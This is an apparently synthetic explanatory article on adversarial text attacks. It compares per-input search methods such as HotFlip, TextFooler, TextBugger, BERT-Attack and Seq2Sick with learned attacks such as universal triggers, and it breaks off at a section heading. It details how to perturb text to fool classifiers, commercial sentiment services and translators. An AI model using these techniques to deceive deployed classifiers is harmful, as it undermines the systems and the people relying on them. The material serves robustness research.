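# Adversarial text attacks that learn a reusable generator compared with attacks that search anew for each input

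## What separates an attack that searches from an attack that learns?

An adversarial text attack changes or adds words in a text so that a language model gives a wrong output, although a person would still give the original answer. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the model under attack the victim model. The victim is often a classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. In a typical case from *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee), a classifier rates the review "this movie is awesome" as positive, but rates it as negative when the words "zoning zoombie" are added before it.

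A search attack, also called an instance-based attack, tries changes to one review until the victim model makes a mistake, then starts over with the next review. A learned attack, or learning-based attack, first fits a phrase or a text-writing model on many reviews, then applies it to reviews not used in the fitting. Le, Park and Lee argued in 2020 that learned attacks are more attractive to attackers. Judging that claim takes both evidence and some simple mathematics, and the mathematics alone rules out one reading of it.

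### Why words are harder to perturb than pixels

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples back to work from 1988. It dates examples that fooled spam filters to 2004, and the discovery that deep image classifiers have the same weakness to 2013. Images made adversarial examples famous because the changes can be invisible. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, each in the direction that increases the model's error. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for a software library of text attacks, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such changes, even though the altered picture looks identical to the original.

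Text has no counterpart to this, because two texts that a reader cannot tell apart are the same text, as TextAttack points out. Nothing lies halfway between "good" and "great", so the attacker has to switch from one word to another, and each switch may change what the sentence means. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, use an attack on an English-to-German translator as their running example. The attack changes "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", and the German output then gives the temperature as 22°C. A reader would hardly notice the edit, but it changes the stated temperature, so it fails any rule that the meaning must stay the same. It passes a looser rule that the text must not look suspicious.

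Choosing replacements by similarity does not remove the difficulty. Many attacks look for substitutes in a word embedding, a table that gives each word numerical coordinates according to the contexts in which it occurs. "Fast" and "slow" occur in much the same contexts, so they end up close together, and a careless attack will swap a word for its opposite. (Roth and colleagues describe a correction that pushes such pairs apart.)

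Every attack needs a constraint set, which defines the rewritings of an input that it may use. One attack may allow only typos, another only synonyms, and a third at most two changed words. Adding a nonsense phrase to the front of a review keeps every original word, but nobody would mistake the result for the original. The leniency of the constraint set has a large effect on how often an attack succeeds, so the success rates of attacks with different constraint sets are not directly comparable.

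### What the attacker can see, and how to count successes

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each number of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most query the model, which means sending it a text and reading the output. NIST separates the case where the model returns confidence scores from the harder case where it returns only a label.

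An attacker without white-box access can also train or obtain a surrogate model, attack it, and send the resulting text to the real victim model. An attack transfers when text made against one model also succeeds against another.

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate. TextAttack describes a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small typo-like edits, against a classifier of film reviews. The classifier already got 43 of the 200 reviews wrong, so the attack skipped those. It succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier was still correct on 29 of the full 200, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Some papers report the first number and some the second, so comparing results across papers requires checking the denominators. Finding a successful edit took about 33 queries on average, and a search attack has to repeat the search for every new review.

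### Two optimisation problems

Write $f$ for the victim, $x$ for an input with correct answer $y$, and $C(x)$ for its constraint set. The loss $\ell$ is a number that rises as the victim puts less probability on the correct answer. A search attack solves this problem separately for each input:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in C(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

A learned attack has a generator $g_\theta$, which turns any input into attack text, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses the parameters once, on a dataset of $N$ inputs:

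$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(g_\theta(x_i)), y_i)$$

For an unseen $x$, the attacker then outputs $g_{\theta^{*}}(x)$. The generator can be a large neural network or something as small as a universal trigger, which is one fixed phrase that the attacker adds to any input. In that case, the generator's parameters are the words of the phrase.

Trained attack generators appeared early in work on images. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to turn an image into an adversarial version of it, instead of optimising the pixels of each image separately. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives their training objective as a sum over the dataset of two penalties, one for changing the image too much and one for failing to produce the desired wrong output. Because only a penalty discourages large changes, a generator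 trained this way can exceed the limit on some inputs if that lowers the total, whereas a search that checks every candidate against a hard constraint cannot.

Amortised optimisation means fitting one model to solve many similar problems. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains that the term refers to spreading out computation, since training takes a lot of it and each later answer takes little. In one of his examples, a trained network handles a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The 0.4 milliseconds excludes training time. The tutorial deals with continuous variables and mostly assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. That assumption is less safe for text, so the speed is more likely to carry over than the quality, because an edit that works on one review may do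 nothing to a near-identical one.

### A generator cannot beat a perfect search

Suppose that both attacks face the same victim and that the generator's output always lies in $C(x)$. For any single input, the generator's text is one member of the constraint set. The maximum over the set is at least as large as the value of any member. That holds for every input, so it holds for the average:

$$\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell(f(g_\theta(x_i)), y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i)$$

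The argument holds for a generator of any size, trained on any amount of data, whether or not the inputs are new. It also holds for a generator that samples its output at random, because the average over draws cannot exceed the best draw.

The same inequality holds for success rates if one replaces the loss with a score of 1 when the victim errs and 0 otherwise. The perfect search must then look for errors, not just high loss, because with more than two classes the highest-loss text does not always make the victim err. For example, the correct class can drop to 40% and still lead if the other classes split the rest.

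The same inequality appears in statistics, where *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the step from optimising each example to fitting one model for all of them as "pulling the max out of the expectation". Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the loss this step causes. A variational autoencoder compresses images into a few numbers, and a helper network estimates, for each image, a probability distribution over those numbers. They compared these estimates with the result of optimising the distribution for each image individually, and called the shortfall the amortisation gap. In units of log-likelihood, it was 1.34 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4.22 on the harder Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 37.47 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs). These experiments involved neither attacks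 nor text, so they don't show how large the gap is for a text generator, but they do show that it can be substantial. A larger helper network cut the Fashion-MNIST gap to 3.09, but a bigger network is not a sure remedy, because *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too flexible a network does worse on data outside its training set.

A toy case shows both the rule and its limits. Take three film reviews and two possible edits.

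| Review | Edit A: put a fixed phrase in front | Edit B: swap one adjective for a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | victim errs | victim is correct |
| 2 | victim errs | victim is correct |
| 3 | victim is correct | victim errs |

A search that tries both edits on each review succeeds three times out of three. An attacker who must use the same edit for all reviews does best with A and succeeds twice. A generator that reads each review before choosing an edit could at most match the search's three successes, if it learned which reviews call for B.

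If the search gets only one attempt per review and starts with B, it succeeds once, while the fixed phrase succeeds twice. Real searches also stop before trying every option. A 19-word review, about the average length in TextAttack's run, has more than 428,000 possible rewritings if each word has 50 substitutes and at most two words change. A search limited to 33 queries tests fewer than one in ten thousand of them. A generator that has learned the victim's weaknesses in training may well produce a better one.

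The two attacks may also face different constraints. If the search may only swap words, it cannot use edit A, so it succeeds once while the fixed phrase succeeds twice. Cremer and colleagues report a real example of this effect on MNIST. In one of their models, a helper network with a flexible family of distributions scored −91.79, where higher is better, while optimising for each image within a simpler family reached only −113.54. The flexible family improved the score more than optimising for each image did, though the comparison somewhat favours the network because the rest of that model had trained alongside the flexible family.

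The remaining case is text that the attacker reuses against another model. Suppose a second classifier errs on all three reviews under edit A and on none under edit B. A perfect search against the original victim chose A, A and B, so it succeeds on only two reviews against the second classifier. The fixed phrase, edit A, succeeds on all three. If the attacker could query the second classifier and search against it directly, the inequality would apply again.

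A learned generator can be fitted as narrowly to its victim model as any search, so its text does not necessarily transfer better to other models. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the output of Baluja and Fischer's image generators transferred rather poorly, but improved when they trained a generator against several networks at once.

### What Le, Park and Lee claimed

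Le and colleagues propose DARCY, a defence against universal triggers, and they discuss learned attacks in the introduction to explain why a defence is worth having. They observe that most existing attacks search for an adversarial example for each specific input and usually involve no learning. They contrast these with a few algorithms that learn to generate adversarial examples effective on "a wide range of unseen inputs".

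They name four. The universal trigger is the fixed phrase described above. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, also distinguish it from most earlier attacks because it does not depend on the input. MALCOM writes comments that mislead fake-news detectors. Seq2Sick targets models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers. The paraphrase network is a neural model that rewords a sentence while keeping its meaning.

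Le and colleagues then give three reasons why attackers should prefer learned attacks:

- They succeed often, because the attacker optimises over an entire dataset and so finds weak points of the model as a whole.
- They transfer well between similar models.
- They make mass attacks possible at a much lower computational cost than instance-based methods.

The evidence for the three advantages of learned attacks is uneven. For success, the passage cites only the universal trigger, which can reduce a classifier's accuracy on the attacked class to near zero by adding two words. For transfer, it cites the universal trigger and MALCOM, which both also worked on unseen models with different architectures. For efficiency, it gives no measurements, only the reasonable argument that an attack that generalises need not start afresh each time. The passage also lists Seq2Sick and the paraphrase network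 as learned attacks, but doesn't use either as evidence for any of the three advantages.

Learning cannot find better attack text than an exhaustive search under the same rules, because a search that could put any two words in front of each review separately would do at least as well as the best single pair. So when a trigger beats search attacks in an experiment, the searches either stopped early or worked under other rules. The rules differed in the experiments of Le and colleagues. On one set of film reviews, the trigger reduced a classifier's accuracy to 1.7% on the examples it tried to turn negative and 0.4% on those it tried to turn positive. But two of the rival search attacks had to keep their text above a threshold of similarity to the original. When Le and colleagues removed the triggered texts that fell below the same threshold, accuracy rose to 29.2% and 28.3%. The trigger is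 still a strong attack after that correction, but a good part of its apparent strength came from looser constraints.

### Three questions that place any method

"Learned" covers too many things to be of much use as a single label. A method's answers to three questions say more.

An attack learns, rather than searches, if the part fitted beforehand itself produces the finished attack text. Fitting something beforehand is not enough, because almost every attack would then qualify. Roth and colleagues describe search attacks that take their candidate words from an embedding, or from a language model that predicts a hidden word from its neighbours. Both have to be trained, but they only supply candidates, and the attack still begins a new search for every text.

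Learned attacks differ in whether the attacker used the victim model during training. Amos distinguishes two ways of training an amortised model. An objective-based loss scores each output by the quantity the attacker wants to optimise, which here means running the text through the victim (or a surrogate) and reading off the loss. The universal trigger is fitted this way. With a regression loss, a slower solver first finds good solutions and the model learns to reproduce them. A generator that imitates the output of a search attack would be of this type, and information about the victim would reach it only through that output. A network that learned to paraphrase from ordinary pairs of sentences fits neither description, because it was trained to paraphrase well, without any use of the victim. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its first rewording to make the victim err.

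Attacks that learn a generator differ in how much selection they still do at test time. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it produces its answer without access to the objective, and semi-amortised if it still uses the objective, usually over several steps. A text generator that produces a single output is fully amortised. If the attacker instead generates fifty outputs, sends each to the victim and keeps one that works, much of the attack is a search again. As long as all the candidates lie in $C(x)$, adding more can only help, though the result can never be better than that of the perfect search. But testing fifty candidates takes up to fifty queries per input, which training the generator in advance was meant to avoid.

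The universal trigger is a clear case because the attacker fits a phrase, consults the victim throughout, and selects nothing afterwards. An off-the-shelf paraphraser whose outputs the attacker screens against the victim is much harder to classify as a learned attack. The paraphraser is a trained model, but it learned to paraphrase, and the attacker finds the victim's mistakes through screening.

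## How does a search attack find an adversarial example for one input?

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the software library, describes 16 published search attacks as combinations of the same four parts. In its opening example, an attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and the victim model's prediction changes from 99% positive to 100% negative. One part of the attack generates possible substitutes, such as "spotless", another filters out unacceptable ones, a third selects which to try, and the fourth tests whether the attack has succeeded.

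### The four parts

The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded. Against a classifier, the goal is usually to produce any wrong label, though an attacker may want a particular one. Against a translation system, it might be to change every word of the output. The constraints determine which edited texts are allowed. The transformation generates possible edits, and the search method determines which edits to try and which to keep.

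| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | word swaps picked by gradient | similar word, same part of speech | beam search |
| TextFooler | nearby words in an embedding | similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | greedy, most important words first |
| TextBugger | misspellings and nearby words | similar sentence | greedy, most important words first |
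| BERT-Attack | words predicted by a language model | similar sentence, limited number of changes | greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues, 2018) | nearby words in an embedding | similar word, fluent text, limited share of changes | genetic algorithm |

Half of the 16 attacks use some form of the greedy search over ranked words. One of these is a black-box version of Seq2Sick, which Le, Park and Lee list as a learned attack.

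Separating the parts of an attack lets researchers see why one attack beats another. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain that papers proposing a new search method often change the constraints too, so it is unclear whether the search itself improved. They cite TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack, in which the two attacks filtered their candidates differently.

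### HotFlip: estimate every swap from one gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks a news classifier that reads text character by character. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the entry for that character and a 0 in the entry for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$ therefore changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1.

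The gradient holds the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to each entry. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results estimates the effect of the swap:

$$\ell(x_{i:\,a \to b}) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the slope is 0.9 for $b$ and 0.2 for $a$ (invented numbers), the estimated rise in loss is 0.7. HotFlip picks the position and character with the largest estimate.

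All the slopes come from one forward pass, which computes the victim model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character swaps, and testing them directly would take one query each.

One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip runs a beam search. It keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for each, tries another swap in each and again keeps the best $b$. With at most $r$ swaps, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every swap at every step would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

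Using a beam of 10 and changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong answer had to have a confidence of 0.9. In one case, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from World news to Science/Technology.

The formula gives an estimate because it uses a slope, which describes tiny changes, to predict the effect of a swap, which is a large change. Roth and colleagues note that it assumes the loss is nearly linear around the text and that words don't interact. They think both assumptions usually fail, though the search still usually succeeds.

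Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, compared three attacks that replaced up to 20% of the words in Yelp reviews. An attack that relied on the gradient alone succeeded 9.1% of the time. A greedy search that tested each replacement on the victim model succeeded 45.0% of the time but took seven times as long as the gradient attack. Their own hybrid used the gradient to choose five words at a time, then tested combinations of replacements on the victim. It succeeded 55.9% of the time and took about a quarter as long as the greedy search. Part of the hybrid's lead over the greedy search may be specific to this victim, which had some random noise switched on that could hide the effect of changing a single word.

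HotFlip did much worse on words once Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to keep the meaning. They allowed only similar words with the same part of speech and did not replace common function words. Against a classifier of film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, about 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly.

### TextFooler: find the important words, then try synonyms

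TextFooler needs no gradients, only the victim's confidence scores. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, begin by deleting each word in turn and querying the victim on what remains. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the score of the correct label:

$$I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x \text{ without word } i)$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance. It then drops function words such as "the" and works through the remaining words, starting with the most important.

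For each word, the attack collects up to 50 neighbours from a word embedding adjusted to move antonyms apart. It discards neighbours whose similarity to the original word is below 0.7, then those with a different part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the new sentence is still close enough in meaning to the original. It queries the victim model only with sentences that pass this check.

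If any candidate changes the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word. In one film review, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" changed the label.

The checks let some bad word substitutions through. For example, one output replaced "shows" with "testify", producing "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In a test on 100 film reviews, people gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time.

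The ranking matters more when the attack may change only a limited number of words. Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of words and held the share of changed words fixed. The accuracy under attack of a victim based on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film reviews. Yoo and colleagues let a random-order attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Its success rate was at most about 20 percentage points below that of an attack that ranked words by deletion, and in one setting it was slightly higher. Much of the ranking's benefit is therefore that the attack needs fewer edits.

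### TextBugger: misspell the word instead

TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, adds misspellings to the list of possible edits. It has five:

- insert a space ("f oolish")
- delete a letter ("folish")
- swap two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh")
- replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
- replace the whole word with a nearby word in an embedding ("silly")

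Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and replace any word outside it with a generic "unknown" symbol. The classifier can no longer identify the misspelled word, but a human reader still understands it.

With white-box access, TextBugger ranks words by gradient. In the black-box version, it first queries the victim on each sentence, discards those that do not get the document's label, and starts with the one the victim classifies most confidently. Within a sentence, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It tries all five edits on each word and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. It stops when the label changes, or gives up if the document's similarity to the original falls to 0.8.

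Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on commercial services of the time. Against Amazon's sentiment classifier, it succeeded on every film review it attacked, changing 1.2% of the words and taking 4.61 seconds per review. Against Google's, it succeeded on 70.1% of reviews and took 33.47 seconds per review. Li and colleagues reported time instead of query counts, so the times partly reflect how fast each service responded.

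### A greedy search on a five-word review

As an example, we can run TextFooler's procedure on the review "a charming and funny film". The probabilities below are invented, and so is the assumption that exactly three substitutes for each content word pass the checks.

| Step | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.94 | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn | "a" 0.94, "charming" 0.71, "and" 0.93, "funny" 0.62, "film" 0.92 | 5 |
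| Replace "funny" | "amusing" 0.85, "humorous" 0.81, "comical" 0.66 | 3 |
| Keep "comical", replace "charming" | "delightful" 0.65, "lovely" 0.61, "quaint" 0.41 | 3 |

Deleting "funny" causes the largest drop in probability, so the search starts with that word. No substitute for it changes the label, but "comical" lowers the probability most, so the search keeps it. Then "quaint" lowers the probability below 0.5, and the search ends with "a quaint and comical film" after 12 queries.

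A full greedy search skips the ranking and tests every substitute at every position before each change. The first round takes nine queries for the three content words. Suppose the best single change is "quaint", which lowers the probability to 0.58. The second round tests the six substitutes for the other two words and finds "comical", which lowers it to 0.41. With the query for the original review, the total is 16. The difference is trivial for five words, but the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length in a full greedy search and only in proportion to the length in a ranked search.

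### Why not try every combination?

With three substitutes for each of three content words, the example has $4^3 - 1 = 63$ possible rewritings, and an attacker could test them all. Yoo and colleagues give the general count as $(T+1)^W - 1$ for $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each. Twenty words with 50 substitutes each have about $10^{34}$ possible rewritings.

Limiting the number of changes can still leave many candidates. A 19-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about 428,000 candidates with up to two changes and about 122 million with up to three. An efficient method that finds the best rewriting for every victim model is also unlikely to exist. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best rewriting is NP-hard, even for some simple classifiers, by showing that it can encode the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. No known method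 solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case.

Greedy search gets around this by never reconsidering earlier choices. Lei and colleagues show when that is provably not too costly. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's desired label when the attack may change only the words at positions $S$. The function is submodular if changes have diminishing returns. For any set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and any position $i$ outside $B$:

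$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B)$$

In the invented review, for example, changing "funny" to "comical" lowers the positive probability by 0.28 on its own, but by only 0.17 once "quaint" is in place.

When $f$ is submodular, greedy search with $m$ changes achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the largest gain that any $m$ changes could achieve. Because returns diminish, some single change always closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original gap is left, which is never more than $1/e$.

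Greedy search can meet this guarantee and still fail to fool the victim model. Suppose the best two changes would raise the score by 10, and the victim makes a mistake once the score has risen by 8. With two changes, greedy search is guaranteed only three quarters of the best possible rise, or 7.5, so it may miss an adversarial example that exists.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of network under strict assumptions. The first is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, the network must omit the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities, and the attack may consider only substitutions that raise the network's internal scores. The second is a recurrent network, which processes the text word by word and carries a memory forward. The memory must be a single number, two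 of the weights must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. Their experiments included a recurrent network with 512 memory units, which the theorem does not cover.

The guarantee doesn't cover TextFooler even on these networks, because TextFooler decides at the start the order in which it will replace words. A full greedy search comes closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions, but computing $f(S)$ exactly would require trying every combination of substitutes at the chosen positions, and practical attacks don't change earlier substitutes.

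In some experiments, greedy search still does well on real victim models. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT model on film reviews, using one set of substitutes. Full greedy search succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best search they tried. They suggest that attacks on models of this kind may be approximately submodular. But none of their searches was exhaustive, so the highest possible success rate could be above 82.4%.

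### Genetic search and substitutes from a language model

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts instead of one. In each generation, it favours the texts that come closest to fooling the victim model, combines pairs by taking each word from one parent or the other, and makes further random changes. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but moves each text towards the best versions found so far. Both methods can recover from an early bad choice that would leave a greedy search stuck, but they need many more queries.

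Recent work still uses the genetic loop. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses it to attack the explanation of a model's prediction rather than the predicted label. Even limited to 10 texts per generation and 10 generations, the genetic search took about 3.5 times as long per example as greedy search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses the loop to make the model predict the wrong label, while trying to keep the altered text as close to the original as possible.

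An embedding gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes substitutes from BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from the surrounding text. The attack ranks words by hiding each one and measuring how much the victim model's output changes. It then runs BERT once on the whole sentence and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates.

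The attack leaves the original words visible to BERT in this second step. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Even with the words visible, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment classification the attack also needs a dictionary to filter out antonyms.

BERT-Attack is a search attack because BERT only supplies candidates, although Li and colleagues call BERT a "perturbation generator". An attack would also be a search attack if a larger language model proposed whole rewritten sentences and the attacker kept whichever one fooled the victim.

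### How many queries does it take?

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. The victim was a BERT classifier trained separately for each dataset. The last three columns show the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset | Average words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
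| Yelp (business reviews) | 157 | 273 | 743 | 6,137 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| Fake News | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

The genetic attack's figures for IMDB and Fake News come from only 50 texts each. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report 827 queries on Yelp instead of 743, and 166 on film reviews averaging 20 words. Weaker victim models take fewer queries to attack. TextFooler needs 524 queries per IMDB review against a small convolutional network, less than half the number it needs against BERT.

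These attacks differ in their substitutes and constraints as well as in their search methods. Yoo and colleagues isolated the search method by giving every search the same substitutes and constraints and attacking the same BERT models. Their average query counts exclude failed attacks.

| Search method | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 29 | 33.7% | 189 |
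| Full greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 516 | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 47.2% | 20,279 |

On Yelp, particle swarm had a success rate 1.4 times as high as the ranked search, but it made over 100 times as many queries. The ranked search would be better for an attacker who pays for each query or who will be cut off by the victim model's owner after a few hundred.

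The success rates in this table are low because the constraints are strict. The ranked search is much like TextFooler, but it required a word similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.7 and checked the whole sentence with a different test that was also strict. It succeeded on 17.0% of film reviews, while TextFooler cut a BERT victim model's accuracy on the same kind of reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

Stricter constraints can lower the number of queries by leaving fewer candidates to test at each word, or raise it by making the search work through more words before it succeeds. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence check, the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131 because the attack succeeded sooner.

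## Is Seq2Sick a learned attack?

Seq2Sick is a search attack because it optimises each text from scratch, although Le and colleagues list it as a learned attack. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) designed it for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a news report into a headline. An encoder converts the input words into numbers, and a decoder then writes the output one word at a time, scoring every word in its vocabulary at each position and usually picking one with a high score.

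A sentence has no single correct translation, so the attacker has to decide what counts as a failure. Changing the output in any way would be too easy a goal. Cheng and colleagues report that HotFlip could alter 98.8% of translations and 76.24% of summaries by changing one input word, but the difference might be only a "the" or an "a". They chose two harder goals: an output that differs from the original at every position, and an output that contains certain keywords.

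### A loss for each goal

Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the victim's score for word $y$ at output position $t$, and let $s_t$ be the word it originally wrote there. To make an output of $M$ words differ at every position, the attacker minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

Each term is the original word's score minus the highest score among the other words. If the original word scores 7 and the next best word scores 5, the term is 2. The term becomes negative once another word scores higher than the original. The floor $-\epsilon$ makes this a hinge loss. Without a floor, the attacker could keep lowering the total by making the term more negative at a position where the original word had already been replaced, while the original words stayed in place elsewhere.

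Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but both the loss and their test of success compare the outputs position by position, which is a weaker requirement. In one of their printed successes, the summary changes from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Both summaries contain "a", "the" and "world", but in different positions.

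For a set $K$ of keywords $k_i$, the loss measures how far each keyword trails the leading word:

$$L_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{i=1}^{|K|} \min_{t}\; m_t\Big(\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\Big\}\Big)$$

The minimum over $t$ selects the position where the keyword is closest to having the highest score, because the attacker does not care where it appears. The mask $m_t$ keeps one keyword from replacing another by setting the loss to infinity at any position where a keyword already has the highest score. Suppose that "police" ranks first at the second position with a score of 6 and "arrest" has 5.5, while at the third position "arrest" is 3 below the top word (invented numbers). Without the mask, the minimum would select the second position, where "arrest" would replace "police". The mask rules out that position, so the attack has to place "arrest" at the third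 position instead.

### Getting from gradients to real words

The victim represents each input word as a vector $x_i$, so an attacker with white-box access can compute which direction to move every vector to lower the loss. But almost no point in that space corresponds to a word. Cheng and colleagues first tried finding the best vectors without any restriction and then replacing each with the nearest real word. With target keywords, this method failed on all 100 Gigaword texts they tried. The best vectors could lie far from any word, and moving to the nearest one then undid the attack.

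Seq2Sick therefore solves a restricted problem. With $\delta_i$ for the change to word $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ for the set of real word vectors, it is:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1\, G(\delta) + \lambda_2\, D(\delta) \quad \text{with every } x_i + \delta_i \text{ in } \mathbb{W}$$

Here $G(\delta)$ is the total length of the changes, and $D(\delta)$ is the total distance from the altered vectors to their nearest real words. Seq2Sick uses projected gradient descent. Each round computes the gradient for all the words in one backward pass, takes a step, and replaces every resulting vector with that of the nearest real word, so the attack returns to actual text after every step. It also optimizes all positions together, whereas a greedy search commits to one word at a time.

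The $\lambda_1$ term, called group lasso, keeps the number of changed words low by penalizing the length of each change $\delta_i$. This penalty pushes small changes toward zero as strongly as large ones. The more common squared-length penalty pushes small changes only weakly, so nearly every word ends up slightly moved and then becomes a different word. Each round of the attack shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a change of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4, while one of length 0.08 disappears and the original word stays.

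The $\lambda_2$ term steers the search away from regions of the embedding space that contain no words. It is zero whenever the text consists of real words, so it can only have an effect between projections. The naive method's failure shows that replacing the vectors with real words once, at the end, is not enough, but it does not show how much each of these additions contributes.

### How often does it work?

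Cheng and colleagues attacked a summariser and an English-to-German translator, both recurrent networks that read whole words. They trained the summariser on 380,000 pairs from Gigaword, a collection of news reports and headlines, and attacked it on 1,000 Gigaword texts averaging 30.1 words. They attacked the translator on 500 sentences averaging 11.5 words.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
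|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The abstract reports high success rates with fewer than three changed words. That holds when the goal is a summary that differs from the original at every position, or an output that contains one chosen keyword. Forcing three keywords into the output required changing about 29% of the words in a news report and 46% of those in a sentence for translation, which is hard to call a slight alteration. On two other news collections, the success rate was about the same for summaries that differ at every position but roughly nine percentage points lower for two keywords.

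The attack also did worse against a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that splits words into pieces. Cheng and colleagues report that its success rate for one keyword was 17% lower. The altered inputs' BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words and short phrases they share with the originals, was also 0.13 lower.

### Does the input keep its meaning?

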